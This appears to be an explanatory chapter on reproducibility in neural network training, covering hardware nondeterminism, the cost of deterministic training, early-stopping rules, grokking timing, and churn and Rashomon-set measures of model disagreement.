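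Moving to another machine adds further differences. Some chips compute $a \times b + c$ with one rounding and others with two. *CertiSum* (Rhyner, Gao and colleagues, 2026) points out that software picks its routines partly by timing them, and different routines add numbers in different orders.

*On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) found that when every seed was fixed, repeated runs on ordinary processors still had identical weights after 10,000 steps, while those on graphics processors diverged within 100 steps.

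### How much variation remains

Summers and Dinneen (2021), in *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, measured how much each source of randomness makes training runs differ. They trained a 14-layer image network on CIFAR-10 to about 90% accuracy, varying one source at a time and holding the others fixed. The sources were the starting weights, the order of the data, the random alterations to the pictures, and the rounding noise from cuDNN, NVIDIA's library of neural network routines. They also tried three combinations of sources, for seven conditions of 100 runs each. The cuDNN noise has no seed, so they could only switch it on or off.

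Churn was 10.7% when only the starting weights varied, 10.5% when only the rounding noise varied, and 10.7% when everything varied at once. An engineer who fixes every seed but not the rounding noise would therefore get almost as much disagreement between runs as one who fixes nothing. Summers and Dinneen suggest that training enlarges any difference to about the same final size. In their tests, changing even one bit in one starting weight led to 10.6% churn.

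Making only the start of a training run identical does little to reduce variation in the results. When Summers and Dinneen kept the first 50 of 500 epochs identical and then allowed randomness, final accuracies varied nearly as much as when the whole run was random. Different methods may explain the apparent conflict with Kwok and colleagues' finding that networks become far less sensitive to disturbed weights after the first 0.5% of training. Kwok and colleagues disturbed the weights once and measured loss barriers, while Summers and Dinneen let the noise continue for 450 epochs and measured the spread in accuracy.

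Zhuang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Randomness in Neural Network Training*, made a similar comparison on several kinds of hardware. They separated the randomness that seeds control from the noise that chips and software libraries introduce (tooling noise). For ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, a large photograph collection, churn was 14.89% with seed-controlled randomness alone and 14.68% with tooling noise alone. Average accuracy was about 76.6% in both cases.

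They also tested Google's TPU, a chip designed to repeat its calculations exactly. They put all 50,000 training pictures into a single mini-batch and changed only the order of the pictures within it. Mathematically, the order does not affect the gradient, but the trained networks still disagreed on some pictures because the chip added the same terms in a different order.

In most of the networks Zhuang and colleagues tested, tooling noise alone caused less churn than the randomness controlled by the seed, though the difference was often small. Their conclusion that engineers should control randomness at every level or not bother is therefore slightly too strong.

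### An attempt to make training fully repeatable

In *Deep Learning Reproducibility and Explainable AI (XAI)*, Leventi-Peetz and Östreich (2022) of Germany's Federal Office for Information Security describe what it took to control every level in practice. They began with a small network of 991,041 weights, which they trained on 2,000 pictures to tell cats from dogs.

Before starting the program, the researchers changed three environment settings. One removed a source of randomness in Python, and the other two restricted TensorFlow and cuDNN to repeatable routines. They then set seeds for Python, TensorFlow and NumPy. Dropout and the random flips, rotations and zooms needed their own seeds.

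After this, repeated runs on any one machine gave the same weights, with or without a graphics processor, but runs on different machines did not. After 90 epochs, the network trained on a machine with an NVIDIA graphics processor had an accuracy of 0.849 and the one trained on an AMD processor had 0.836, and their weights were completely different.

The second network, a small version of a design called Xception, was harder to make repeatable. Leventi-Peetz and Östreich also had to set seeds for the starting weights of individual layers, and even then the runs repeated only on ordinary processors. They tried to make the graphics processor carry out its operations one at a time, but the instructions had no effect. They finally replaced the network's image filters, which were designed to reduce computation, with standard ones and removed the shortcuts that add a block's input to its output.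 The new network was repeatable on a graphics processor, but they write that it had "little in common" with the original. Repeatable training of the original design took about 52 seconds per epoch on an ordinary processor, compared with 18 seconds for unrepeatable training on a graphics processor.

According to *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* (2024), settings that make training repeatable on one type of graphics processor don't make the results match those from another type, and the resulting networks can have similar accuracy but very different predictions. *Impacts of floating-point non-associativity on reproducibility for HPC and deep learning applications* (2024) adds that the documentation of PyTorch, a widely used library, may be wrong or incomplete about which functions are repeatable. To check whether a training run repeats, an engineer should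 therefore run it twice and compare the weights.

### What exact repetition costs

*DASH* (Qiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) reports that companies that train large language models increasingly make their training repeatable. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) describes the training software of one such model, DeepSeek-V4, as deterministic from end to end.

Fixing the order of addition slows computation because parts of the chip have to wait for others. Qiang and colleagues studied this in attention, the operation with which a language model relates the words of a text to one another. Fixing the order slowed its gradient computation by up to 37.9%. They then rearranged the work to reduce the waiting, which made the repeatable version up to 1.28 times as fast as before.

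The table compares the reported overhead for whole training steps or runs. The comparison is rough because each figure is relative to that project's own baseline for ordinary training.

| Source | What repeats exactly | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Summers and Dinneen | Runs on one machine | About 15% slower |
| Zhuang and colleagues | Runs on one type of graphics processor | 1.01 to 2.11 times the computing time for ten common image networks, and up to 7.46 times for a test network with large filters |
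| Megatron Core, software for language models, as cited by Rhyner and colleagues | Runs with the same hardware and division of work | 2% more time |
| Rhyner and colleagues | Runs on AMD and NVIDIA chips, however the chips divide the work | 11.8% to 60.5% more time with larger inputs |
| Donaghy and colleagues | Steps on NVIDIA, Apple and ordinary processors | 5.2 to 6.8 times as long |

Rhyner and colleagues reduced the computation needed to get identical results on different chips by making the order of addition irrelevant. Numbers added without intermediate rounding give the same sum in any order. They train with 4-bit numbers, which have so few digits that a 32-bit running total usually has room for the exact sum. In one test, it had room for 99.2% of matrix multiplication results. Their program uses a quick check to identify which results are certain to be exact and computes the others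 with a slower, exact method. In a 200-step trial, a language model with 8 billion weights came out identical on AMD and NVIDIA chips.

Donaghy and colleagues instead made every chip add numbers in the same order. They trained a language model with 1.6 billion weights and published its training data, code and a checkpoint for every 100 steps. Anyone can recompute a single step on an ordinary computer and compare the result with the published one. Partly because training was so slow, they trained the model on about a tenth as much text as a comparable model, and it scores lower on standard tests.

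Repeatability on one machine is probably practical for a network as small as an aircraft detector. Repeatability across different chips would matter more over the life of an aircraft, since the engineers are likely to replace their training computers long before the airline retires the aircraft.

### What one repeatable run shows

Exact repetition is useful for finding errors. If the loss jumps at step 30,000, an engineer can rerun training to that step and look at what happened. If a code change that should have no effect alters the weights, the code has a fault. Without exact repetition, the engineer can't easily tell such a fault from rounding noise.

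Donaghy and colleagues point out that a few training examples are enough to plant a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers. If a faithful rerun of the training never matches the published weights exactly, an auditor can't rule out that someone used extra training data.

Repeating a run with the same seed does not show what other seeds would have produced. Ten runs with seed 1001 give the same result ten times, so the spread between them is zero even if that result is unusual. *Deterministic Implementations for Reproducibility in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports five fully repeatable runs in which networks learned to play the video game Breakout. Their learning curves overlapped exactly, but the shared curve was less stable than those of the other groups of runs. Someone who saw only that the five runs agreed could have concluded that the training was unusually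 reliable.

The recorded seed may also be the one that happened to give the best result out of many. *An algorithmic framework for the optimization of deep neural networks architectures* (2023) reports the errors of forecasting networks trained with 80 seeds on each of two data sets. The largest error was twice the lowest on one data set and five times the lowest on the other. The researchers had optimised the seed along with the other settings, and none of the 80 seeds beat the one they had chosen.

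Selecting the best run can look like an improvement in the method even when accuracy varies little between runs. The accuracy of Summers and Dinneen's networks had a standard deviation of 0.26 percentage points when all sources of randomness varied. If the accuracies follow a normal distribution, the best of 80 runs should be about 2.4 standard deviations, or 0.6 points, above the average.

A fixed seed also does not keep a network's behaviour stable when something else changes. Suppose the detector's engineers add 200 pictures of gliders and retrain with seed 1001. The program now shuffles a longer list, so the mini-batches are different from the first epoch onward, and training enlarges the difference. The new network will differ from the old one partly because of what the new pictures contain and partly because the changed shuffle amounts to a new random draw.

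They can retrain on the old pictures with several other seeds to judge how much of the change is due to the random draw. If those networks disagree with the installed one on 10% of the test tiles, and the network trained with the extra pictures disagrees with it on 11%, most of the changed decisions may have nothing to do with gliders.

### Publishing the weights

Engineers don't need to repeat a training run if they keep or publish the trained weights. Ravi and colleagues list this among current recommendations for reproducible research, alongside setting a seed. Running a trained image network is also much less sensitive to hardware than training one, because rounding errors have little opportunity to grow in a single calculation. When Leventi-Peetz and Östreich ran a ready-made network on two machines, it gave "cocker spaniel" a probability of 0.56763 on one and 0.56762 on the other.

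Rounding differences have more chances to change the output when a language model writes a long text, because each word affects the next. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* cites tests of a model with 7 billion weights in which accuracy varied by up to nine percentage points depending on the number and type of graphics processors and how many requests they handled together.

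In *The learner who does not learn*, Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz (2026) fine-tuned a language model to score higher on an automatic measure of good tutoring. They trained each version once and did not fix the training seed, so nobody can repeat the training exactly. But they released the resulting adapters, small sets of additional weights that modify the original model, so others can rerun every analysis in the paper without repeating the training.

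Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz acknowledge that their adapters give no estimate of how much the results would vary between runs, but they argue that their main result is too extreme to be luck. After fine-tuning, the model planned five learning activities for each student and made the same teaching choices in all five, in every case they tested. The argument is convincing because this happened with all four sizes of adapter, each with its own random starting weights. The same argument wouldn't support a claim that one size was slightly better than another.

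Published weights don't prove which data and code produced them, so Donaghy and colleagues also released the means to check individual steps. After an incident, an investigator with the detector's weights and the camera's recording can find out whether the network missed the glider. To learn whether the next version is likely to miss it too, someone has to train several networks with different seeds and test them on the same recording.

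## How the stopping point is chosen and what it changes

An engineer who has fixed the seed, the data and the arithmetic can repeat a run exactly, but still has to choose which step's weights to keep. Every step produces a different set of weights, so one run contains thousands of candidate networks. Prechelt (1998), in *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, wrote that most researchers choose their stopping criterion "in an ad-hoc fashion" or stop training interactively, meaning that someone watches the error and decides when to stop. Apicella, Isgrò and colleagues (2026), in *Don't stop me now*, write that the score used to pick the checkpoint is still often chosen heuristically or ad hoc.

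### Why the validation loss leaves room for choice

Training for too long can cause overfitting, in which the network fits accidental details of its training pictures and gets worse on new ones. Introductory texts usually draw the training loss as a smooth curve that keeps falling, and the validation loss as a smooth curve that falls to a single minimum and then rises. If real curves looked like that, engineers could stop at the first rise and keep the weights from the previous check.

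Prechelt printed a real validation error curve from a small network, with two hidden layers of four neurons each, that classified glass samples. The curve had 16 local minima before severe overfitting began at about epoch 400, and four of these were lower than any earlier point. The best stopping point was epoch 205. Finding it took about seven times as much training as stopping shortly after the first deep minimum, at epoch 45, and lowered the validation error by only 1.1%.

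Prechelt's *Early Stopping*, a book chapter on the same experiments, gives two reasons for the jagged shape. Training moves the weights in steps of finite size, and some of these steps make the network worse. The validation set is also a limited sample, so its error is only an estimate of the error on new data. The minima tend to have similar validation errors but can be many epochs apart. A slightly different validation set could therefore change which minimum is lowest, and the engineer would keep the weights from epoch 45 instead of epoch 205. The test error would barely change, but the network would have had 160 fewer epochs of training.

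### Prechelt's three families of stopping rules

Write $E_{va}(t)$ for the validation error after epoch $t$, $E_{tr}(t)$ for the training error, and $E_{opt}(t)$ for the lowest validation error up to epoch $t$. The generalisation loss is the percentage by which the current validation error exceeds the lowest one so far:

$$GL(t) = 100\left(\frac{E_{va}(t)}{E_{opt}(t)} - 1\right).$$

The rule $GL_\alpha$ stops training after the first epoch in which $GL(t) > \alpha$. With $GL_5$, training ends when the validation error is more than 5% above its lowest value so far.

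A rise in the validation error may be temporary if the training error is still falling fast. The PQ rules allow for this. They divide training into strips of $k$ epochs (Prechelt used five) and measure the progress within each strip:

$$P_k(t) = 1000\left(\frac{\sum_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{tr}(t')}{k\,\min_{t'=t-k+1}^{t} E_{tr}(t')} - 1\right).$$

This number is large when the strip's average training error is well above its minimum. $PQ_\alpha$ stops training at the end of the first strip for which $GL(t)/P_k(t) > \alpha$.

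The UP rules depend on how many times the validation error rises, regardless of the size of each rise. $UP_s$ stops training after $s$ successive strips in which the error is higher at the end of the strip than at the end of the previous one.

Under all three kinds of rule, the engineer keeps the weights that gave the lowest validation error during the run, rather than the final weights. None of the rules is guaranteed to end a run, so Prechelt also stopped training when progress fell below 0.1 or after 3,000 epochs.

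Suppose the detector's engineers check the validation error at the end of each strip and get these values:

| Check | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Validation error | 0.30 | 0.25 | 0.24 | 0.26 | 0.23 | 0.25 | 0.27 |
| Generalisation loss (%) | 0 | 0 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 | 8.7 | 17.4 |
| Successive rises | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 2 |

$GL_5$ stops training at check 4, because 8.3 is more than 5, and the engineers keep the network with an error of 0.24. $UP_2$ continues past the single rise at check 4 and stops at check 7, so they keep the network with an error of 0.23.

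A PQ rule also depends on the training error. If the training errors in the strip before check 4 were 0.20, 0.19, 0.18, 0.17 and 0.16, progress would be 125 and the quotient would be 8.3/125, or about 0.07. Even $PQ_{0.5}$, the quickest PQ rule Prechelt tested, would let training continue. If the training error had fallen only from 0.1610 to 0.1600 in the same strip, progress would be about 3 and the quotient about 2.7, which is enough for $PQ_2$ to stop training.

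Many engineers today stop training after a set number of checks without a new best score, a number called the patience. In the example, a patience of 1 gives the network with an error of 0.24 and a patience of 2 gives the one with 0.23. Patience resembles the UP rules but compares each score with the best so far instead of the previous one. If the errors after 0.23 had been 0.27 and 0.26, training would have stopped with a patience of 2 but continued under $UP_2$, because the error fell from 0.27 to 0.26.

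### What a slower rule gains

Prechelt tested 14 rules from the three families on 12 real-world data sets with between 214 and 7,200 examples. He divided each data set into training, validation and test examples in three ways, and trained 12 network designs three times on each division. That made 1,296 runs, all starting from random weights between −0.5 and 0.5. He applied all 14 rules to every run, so differences between runs could not affect the comparison.

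On average, the slowest rules gave a test error about 4% lower than the fastest rules did, but training took about four times as long. The 4% is relative, so an error rate of 10% would fall to about 9.6%. No family of rules was much better than the others. For a single run, Prechelt found the best balance of error and training time with $UP_3$, $UP_4$ and $UP_6$. He recommended the GL rules for engineers who make several runs and keep the best.

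Prechelt's choice of stopping rule often changed which network he would have kept. In 59% of the runs, $UP_2$ found the lowest validation error that any of the 14 rules found. In the other 41%, using $UP_2$ would have meant keeping a different checkpoint from the one chosen by the most successful rule. Even $PQ_3$, the best rule by this measure, missed the lowest error in 20% of the runs. Prechelt compared only the networks' errors, so his results don't show how many individual decisions changed with the checkpoint.

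He also found that fast rules make the training time more predictable, while slow ones make the quality of the network more predictable. A slow rule is probably the better choice for the detector, because unpredictable quality affects pilots, whereas an unpredictable training time inconveniences engineers. The GL rules did especially badly on a data set about buildings. One of that data set's three divisions was the only one in the study that kept the examples in chronological order. Engineers would be using a similar division if they trained the detector on one season's flights and validated it on the next season's.

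These networks were tiny by current standards, with at most 32 neurons in a hidden layer, and Prechelt expected similar behaviour only on tasks of roughly the same size and difficulty. His finding that the minima have similar errors but occur at very different times in training may carry over to larger networks better than the exact figures of 4% and fourfold.

### How starting weights and stopping points combine in linear regression

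Linear regression predicts a number from a weighted sum of the inputs. It is simple enough to show exactly how much of the starting weights is left at any stopping point. With a squared error, the average loss over the training data is, apart from a constant,

$$L(w) = \tfrac{1}{2}(w - w^*)^\top B\,(w - w^*),$$

where $w^*$ is the set of weights with the lowest loss and $B$ is a matrix that depends only on the training inputs. The gradient is $B(w - w^*)$. One can choose axes along which $B$ acts on each direction separately, so that in direction $i$ it simply multiplies by a number $\lambda_i$. This number is the average squared size of the training inputs in that direction. A gradient step with learning rate $\eta$ is then

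$$w_{i,t+1} = w_{i,t} - \eta\lambda_i\,(w_{i,t} - w_i^*).$$

Subtracting $w_i^*$ from both sides shows that each step multiplies the distance from the optimum by $1 - \eta\lambda_i$. After $t$ steps, therefore,

$$w_{i,t} = (1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\, w_{i,0} + \big[1 - (1-\eta\lambda_i)^t\big]\, w_i^*.$$

The weight is a mixture of its starting value and its optimum, and the stopping point sets the proportions. The table gives the share of the starting value that remains when $\eta = 0.1$.

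| $\lambda_i$ | After 50 steps | After 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5% | practically none |
| 0.01 | 95% | 61% |
| 0 | 100% | 100% |

Suppose two runs on the same data start at 1 and −1 in the direction with $\lambda_i = 0.01$. After 500 steps, their weights still differ by about 1.2 in this direction. A typical training input has a size of 0.1 in this direction, so the two predictions differ by about 0.12. For an unusual input with a size of 1, they differ by about 1.2. So the two models can look almost the same on validation data and still disagree strongly on rare inputs.

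The effect of the stopping point depends on the starting weights. If the optimum is 1, a run that starts at −1 reaches −0.90 after 50 steps and −0.21 after 500. A run that starts at 1 doesn't move in this direction, so its weight is the same whenever the engineer stops.

When $\lambda_i = 0$, the training data contain no information about the direction, and training never changes the starting value along it. This is common when a model has more weights than training examples. *Early Stopping without a Validation Set* (Mahsereci, Balles and colleagues, 2017) uses a regression problem with 50 weights and 20 training examples. At least 30 directions must therefore have $\lambda_i = 0$, and no stopping rule can remove the influence of the starting weights in those directions.

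Linear regression has a convex loss, so two runs can only move closer together as training continues. In a deep network, the starting weights also affect which region of low loss the run enters, and the gradients change as the weights move, so the formula describes only part of how a deep network trains.

### When a principled rule exists

The starting weights can determine whether stopping early helps. For example, a model with one weight might do best on new data when that weight is 1, but fit its training set best at 1.5 because the training set is a small sample. A run that starts at 0 passes 1 on its way to 1.5, so stopping at the right moment gives a better model than training to the end. A run that starts at 3 falls to 1.5 without reaching 1, so stopping early can only make the model worse.

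Mahsereci and colleagues trained a model with 1,000 weights on the same problem from two starting points, changing only the starting weights. The model overfitted from one start, but from the other its test loss levelled off and didn't rise again.

They proposed a stopping rule based on statistics instead of a validation set. Let $g_k$ be the gradient for weight $k$, averaged over all $M$ training examples, and let $\hat\Sigma_k$ be the variance of that gradient between examples. If the true gradient were zero, sampling noise alone would give $g_k^2$ an average size of $\hat\Sigma_k/M$. With $D$ weights in total, the rule stops training when

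$$\frac{M}{D}\sum_{k=1}^{D}\frac{g_k^2}{\hat\Sigma_k} < 1.$$

At that point, the remaining gradient is no larger than we would expect from random variation in a finite data set, so further training is likely to fit noise.

The new rule is most useful when data are scarce. Mahsereci and colleagues tested it on a breast cancer data set with 200 training examples. In one run, they set aside 60 of these for validation, but the validation loss fell throughout and never indicated a stopping point. In the other, they trained on all 200, and the new rule stopped the run at an acceptable though not ideal moment. This run's test loss was lower than any the first run reached. On handwritten digits, with 10,000 validation pictures, the validation loss was a good guide. When every step used the whole training set, the new rule stopped slightly too early, with a test loss of about 0.12 compared with 0.09.

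The rule assumes that the run passes a better point on its way to the training optimum, which is false for some starting weights. It also treats the weights as independent of each other, and users must still choose how to group the weights and how much to smooth the noisy signal. Prechelt mentions an earlier method that calculates a stopping point without validation data, but the analysis behind it covers only networks in which training changes the output weights alone. Another earlier analysis covers training with very many examples and concludes that early stopping is of no use there.

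Even with a perfect stopping rule, engineers would get only the best network from one training run. A different seed would give them a different run and a different best network.

### Which score picks the checkpoint

Engineers who use a validation set must choose a score to compute on it. The usual loss for classification is cross-entropy, which is $-\log p$ for each picture, where $p$ is the probability the network gives the right answer. Accuracy depends only on whether the right answer got the highest probability.

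Loss and accuracy can move in opposite directions. Suppose $p$ is the probability a network gives to the correct class. An early checkpoint classifies 85 of 100 pictures correctly with $p = 0.8$ and the other 15 wrongly with $p = 0.3$, for an average cross-entropy of 0.37. A later checkpoint gets 90 right with $p = 0.95$ and ten wrong with $p = 0.01$, for an average of 0.51. The loss has risen by more than a third although the network makes fewer mistakes, because it gives the correct class almost no probability in the mistakes that remain. An engineer would therefore keep the early checkpoint if choosing by loss but the later one if choosing by accuracy.

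Apicella and colleagues measured how much the stopping point matters by comparing two ways of choosing it. They trained small networks on 26 tabular datasets for 20,000 epochs, and ResNet-50 on two photograph datasets. For each run, they first picked the checkpoint with the best validation score from the whole run. They then compared it with the checkpoint they would have kept if they had stopped once the score had not improved for 20 epochs. The two procedures differ only in patience, the number of epochs training may continue without improvement, which is unlimited in the first and 20 in the second.

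They then calculated how far the chosen checkpoint's test score fell below the best test score in the full run. The table gives the 95th percentile of this shortfall across runs for networks trained with cross-entropy and judged by accuracy.

| Data | Validation score | Full run | Patience of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Cross-entropy | 18.3% | 18.3% |
| Photographs | Accuracy | 1.8% | 3.0% |
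| Tables | Cross-entropy | 12.5% | 17.1% |
| Tables | Accuracy | 10.4% | 19.8% |

On photographs, the choice between cross-entropy and accuracy mattered far more than the patience. On tabular data, accuracy was slightly better than cross-entropy for picking a checkpoint from a full run, but worse when it was also used to decide when to stop. This is probably because accuracy on a small validation set changes in jumps and often stays level for a while. Apicella and colleagues did not count a tie as an improvement, so training stopped if accuracy stayed level for 20 epochs.

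They found no score that was best in every case, and the order changed again with other training losses and other measures of performance. Their shortfalls are also somewhat overstated, since the best of thousands of test scores is partly luck and no engineer could have known which checkpoint had it. They tried only one value of patience, so their results don't show whether 50 would have been much better than 20.

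The mismatch can be larger when a model has to act instead of classify. In *Retrieval-Augmented LLM Agents*, Ferraz, Deffayet and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned language models to do household tasks in ALFWorld, a text-controlled simulated home. They trained the models on records of a scripted expert's successful attempts, and the validation loss measured how well the models predicted the expert's actions in other records.

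One study trained a model with 8 billion weights for 50 epochs and tested checkpoints along the way to see how long training should last. The validation loss typically reached its lowest point within the first few epochs and then rose steadily. But the share of tasks the model completed often kept rising for much longer, including on kinds of tasks that were not in the training data. In some settings, the best checkpoint came near the end of the 50 epochs. The same pattern appeared in a second environment, with school science experiments.

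Validation loss may be a poor guide to task success because a household task can be completed in many ways. A model that fetches the cup before opening the cupboard scores poorly at predicting the expert's actions, even if it finishes the job. However, longer training was not reliably better, because some late checkpoints suddenly did much worse. Ferraz and colleagues stopped using validation loss to end training and instead trained for a fixed 10 or 30 epochs in their main experiments, partly to limit computing costs.

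The aircraft detector's loss on single image tiles is likewise only a stand-in for what the pilot needs, a timely and steady track on the display. Two checkpoints with the same loss could differ in how many frames they need to pick up a glider, and engineers can measure this difference only by running the whole system on recorded flights.

### Improvement after a long wait

A network that has begun to overfit can improve again with more training, so stopping at the first lasting rise in validation loss may be too early. In 2019, Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues described epoch-wise double descent, in which the test error falls, rises and then falls again as training continues. They saw it most clearly in large image networks when some of the training labels were wrong. An engineer who waits only a few epochs for the validation loss to improve would stop before the second descent.

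Grokking is a more extreme case. Power and colleagues introduced the term in 2022 to describe how some networks learn small mathematical tasks, such as addition on a clock face, where 7 + 5 is 2 if the clock has ten hours. A network may soon answer every training example correctly while doing no better than chance on new ones. Thousands of steps later, it quite suddenly begins to answer the new ones correctly. Researchers have since analyzed some of these networks to find the circuits that do the calculation.

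*How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measures the delay for seed $s$ as

$$\Delta E_s = \max\{0,\; E_{\text{val},s} - E_{\text{train},s}\},$$

where $E_{\text{train},s}$ is the first epoch with a training accuracy of 99% and $E_{\text{val},s}$ the first with a validation accuracy of 98%. The delay can be zero for one seed and positive for another. The study therefore trains ten networks of each size and counts a size as consistently grokking only if all ten show a delay.

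Training for as long as possible isn't safe either. *Detecting overfitting in Neural Networks during long-horizon grokking using Random Matrix Theory* (2026) describes "anti-grokking", a decline in test accuracy when training continues after the network has generalised. The decline occurred with every seed in the study, though not at exactly the same step.

### How much the timing varies between runs

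If a network improves suddenly during training, stopping near the jump can make slower runs look like failures. In *Grokking Is Conditional and Fragile*, Ootani (2026) trained a language model with 11,856 weights to add numbers on a ten-hour clock. In one setting, the networks from all ten seeds generalised, but the jump came anywhere between about epoch 320 and epoch 760. An engineer who stopped every run at epoch 500 would have concluded that the method works with some seeds and fails with others.

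The seeds in this experiment changed the division of the data and the order of the examples, but every run started from the same pre-trained weights. The spread therefore does not measure the effect of varying the starting weights. The networks also generalised only slightly after memorising their training examples, which is a short delay for grokking.

Ootani also changed the number of processor threads, which alters only the order in which the computer adds numbers. In 49 of 300 pairs of runs with the same seed, this changed whether the network reached 70% accuracy on new examples within the time allowed. The overall success rate did not detectably change, because about as many runs switched from failure to success as from success to failure. A researcher with only one run at each thread setting could easily have concluded that the number of threads helps or prevents learning, and Ootani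 reports almost making that mistake.

More data can remove much of this dependence on the seed, which was strongest when the data were barely sufficient. On a harder task, with four input numbers and 10,000 possible questions, Ootani found that four of ten seeds succeeded with 2,000 training questions and all ten with 3,000.

The order of the training examples can also determine when, or whether, a network generalises. In *The Order Is The Message*, LeDoux (2026) trained networks on arithmetic that wraps around at 9,973, as the hours on a clock do at 12. The networks saw only 0.3% of the possible questions, and only the order of the examples varied. Two orders repeated in every epoch gave 99.5% accuracy after 487 and 659 epochs. With the usual reshuffling, accuracy was 0.3% after 5,000 epochs, and an order designed to hinder learning prevented it entirely.

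Other studies find that the seed affects the timing less than it did in Ootani's experiments. *Quantifying the Memorization-to-Generalization Transition* (2026) ran each of ten configurations with five seeds. The standard deviation of the time to grokking was typically 8% of the average and at most 18%. Differences in starting weights accounted for only 1–2% of the variance in the logarithm of that time, partly because the time varied widely between configurations.

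A spread of 8% can still matter if the training budget is tight. If the average time to grokking is 50,000 steps, an 8% spread is a standard deviation of 4,000 steps, and a budget of 50,000 steps would end roughly half the runs too soon. The largest spread occurred in a configuration close to the limit of what the network could learn, where random fluctuations could determine whether it generalised within the 150,000-step budget.

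Differences between seeds also complicate attempts to forecast the jump. *First-Passage Prediction of Grokking Delay* (2026) predicts the delay from how fast a measured quantity decays during training. Across 13 runs that differed only in their seeds, the standard deviation of this rate was 32% of its average. *Spectral Entropy Collapse as a Phase Transition in Delayed Generalisation* (2026) uses a different signal, which explains about 54% of the variation in timing. It recommends a margin of 6,000 steps either way, although one of its networks generalised after only 1,600 steps.

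All of these networks learned small, exact mathematical tasks, where one rule gives every answer. Recognising aircraft in photographs is very different, and none of these experiments shows that a detector would improve so abruptly. Even so, the experiments show that a single run that fails by a deadline is poor evidence that the training method fails.

### Stopping by budget or by hand

Many training runs end when they reach the planned number of steps. This can happen even with automatic stopping rules. In 125 of Prechelt's 1,296 runs, at least one rule had not stopped training by the limit of 3,000 epochs.

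A budget can affect a run long before its end. Engineers often lower the learning rate gradually so that it reaches zero at the last step. If the learning rate starts at $\eta_0$ and falls in a straight line over $T$ steps, then

$$\eta_t = \eta_0\left(1 - \frac{t}{T}\right).$$

If the learning rate falls linearly to zero over a run, then at step 5,000 it is half its starting value in a run of 10,000 steps but three quarters of it in a run of 20,000. The two runs therefore have different weights almost from the beginning, even with the same seed and exact arithmetic. To reproduce a checkpoint from the middle of a run, engineers need to know the run's planned length.

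People also intervene during training. Zhang, Lu and Deng (2025) note in *Interactive Training* that the team training OPT, Meta's 2022 large language model, had to restart it by hand at least 35 times because of hardware failures. When the loss began to diverge, the team also chose by hand which earlier checkpoint to return to. The final weights depended on these decisions, so they cannot be reproduced from the random seed alone.

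To make such interventions easier, Zhang and colleagues built software that lets a person or an AI model change the learning rate, replace training data or return to an earlier checkpoint without ending the run. In one test, an expert adjusted the learning rate while watching the loss, and the validation loss was lower than with a fixed schedule. In another, they started training with a learning rate that was far too high, and a language model reading the training log lowered it in time for the run to recover. Both tests are demonstrations and don't measure how much interventions usually help.

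They acknowledge that different experts would intervene differently and get different networks, so their software logs every command to let someone replay the run. A replay gives the same weights only if the arithmetic also repeats exactly, and the log is much less useful for a new run. For example, the detector's engineers might halve the learning rate at step 12,000 because the loss jumped. If they then retrain with new pictures of gliders, the loss may jump at step 9,000 instead, or not at all, and someone will have to decide again what to do.

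## How often equally accurate models disagree

Training runs can differ because of the seed, the rounding or the stopping point, but a pilot notices only when two networks give different answers. Two equally accurate networks may disagree rarely or often, and the figures researchers report for disagreement don't all measure the same thing.

### Counting disagreements

Churn compares two networks, $f$ and $g$, on $n$ inputs:

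$$C(f,g) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[f(x_i) \neq g(x_i)\big].$$

The term in the sum is 1 if the networks give different answers to input $x_i$ and 0 if they give the same one. When a task has only two answers, such as whether a tile contains an aircraft, the networks disagree exactly when one is right and the other wrong. If their error rates are $e_f$ and $e_g$, and both are wrong on a share $b$ of the inputs, then

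$$C = (e_f - b) + (e_g - b) = e_f + e_g - 2b.$$

If two networks are each wrong on 5% of inputs in a two-class task, their churn (the share of inputs on which they disagree) is $10\% - 2b$, where $b$ is the share of inputs both get wrong. Churn therefore ranges from 0%, when they share all their errors, to 10%, when they share none. If the errors are independent, both networks are wrong on $0.05 \times 0.05 = 0.25\%$ of inputs, and churn is 9.5%. With more than two classes, the networks can also give different wrong answers to the same input, but churn still lies between 0% and 10%.

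Independent errors would be surprising, because some tiles are harder than others. Suppose 10% of the tiles are so unclear that each network's answer is a coin toss, while every network gets the rest right. Each network then has an error rate of 5%, and two of them disagree on half of the unclear tiles, so churn is also 5%.

Other measures describe a whole group of models. The Rashomon set contains every model whose error is close to the lowest possible:

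$$\mathcal{R}_\epsilon = \{ f \in \mathcal{F} : L(f) \le L^* + \epsilon \}.$$

Here $\mathcal{F}$ contains all the models under consideration, $L$ is the error on held-out data, $L^*$ is the lowest error in $\mathcal{F}$, and $\epsilon$ is the margin. The statistician Leo Breiman introduced the name to machine learning in 2001. It comes from the film *Rashomon*, in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event. Nobody can list all the good settings of a large network's weights, so researchers train a set of networks and keep those whose error is within $\epsilon$ of the best network's. The networks they keep form the empirical Rashomon set, $R_\epsilon$.

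If models in the set disagree on individual cases, the task has predictive multiplicity. Ambiguity measures it as the share of inputs on which at least two models in the set disagree:

$$\mathrm{Amb}(R_\epsilon) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}\big[\text{some } f, g \in R_\epsilon \text{ have } f(x_i) \neq g(x_i)\big].$$

Ambiguity can be far higher than churn because one differing model is enough to make a tile ambiguous. If each of 100 networks independently has a 1% chance of departing from the usual answer on a tile, any two of them disagree about 2% of the time, but the chance that at least one departs is $1 - 0.99^{100}$, or about 63%.

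### Which random choices matter

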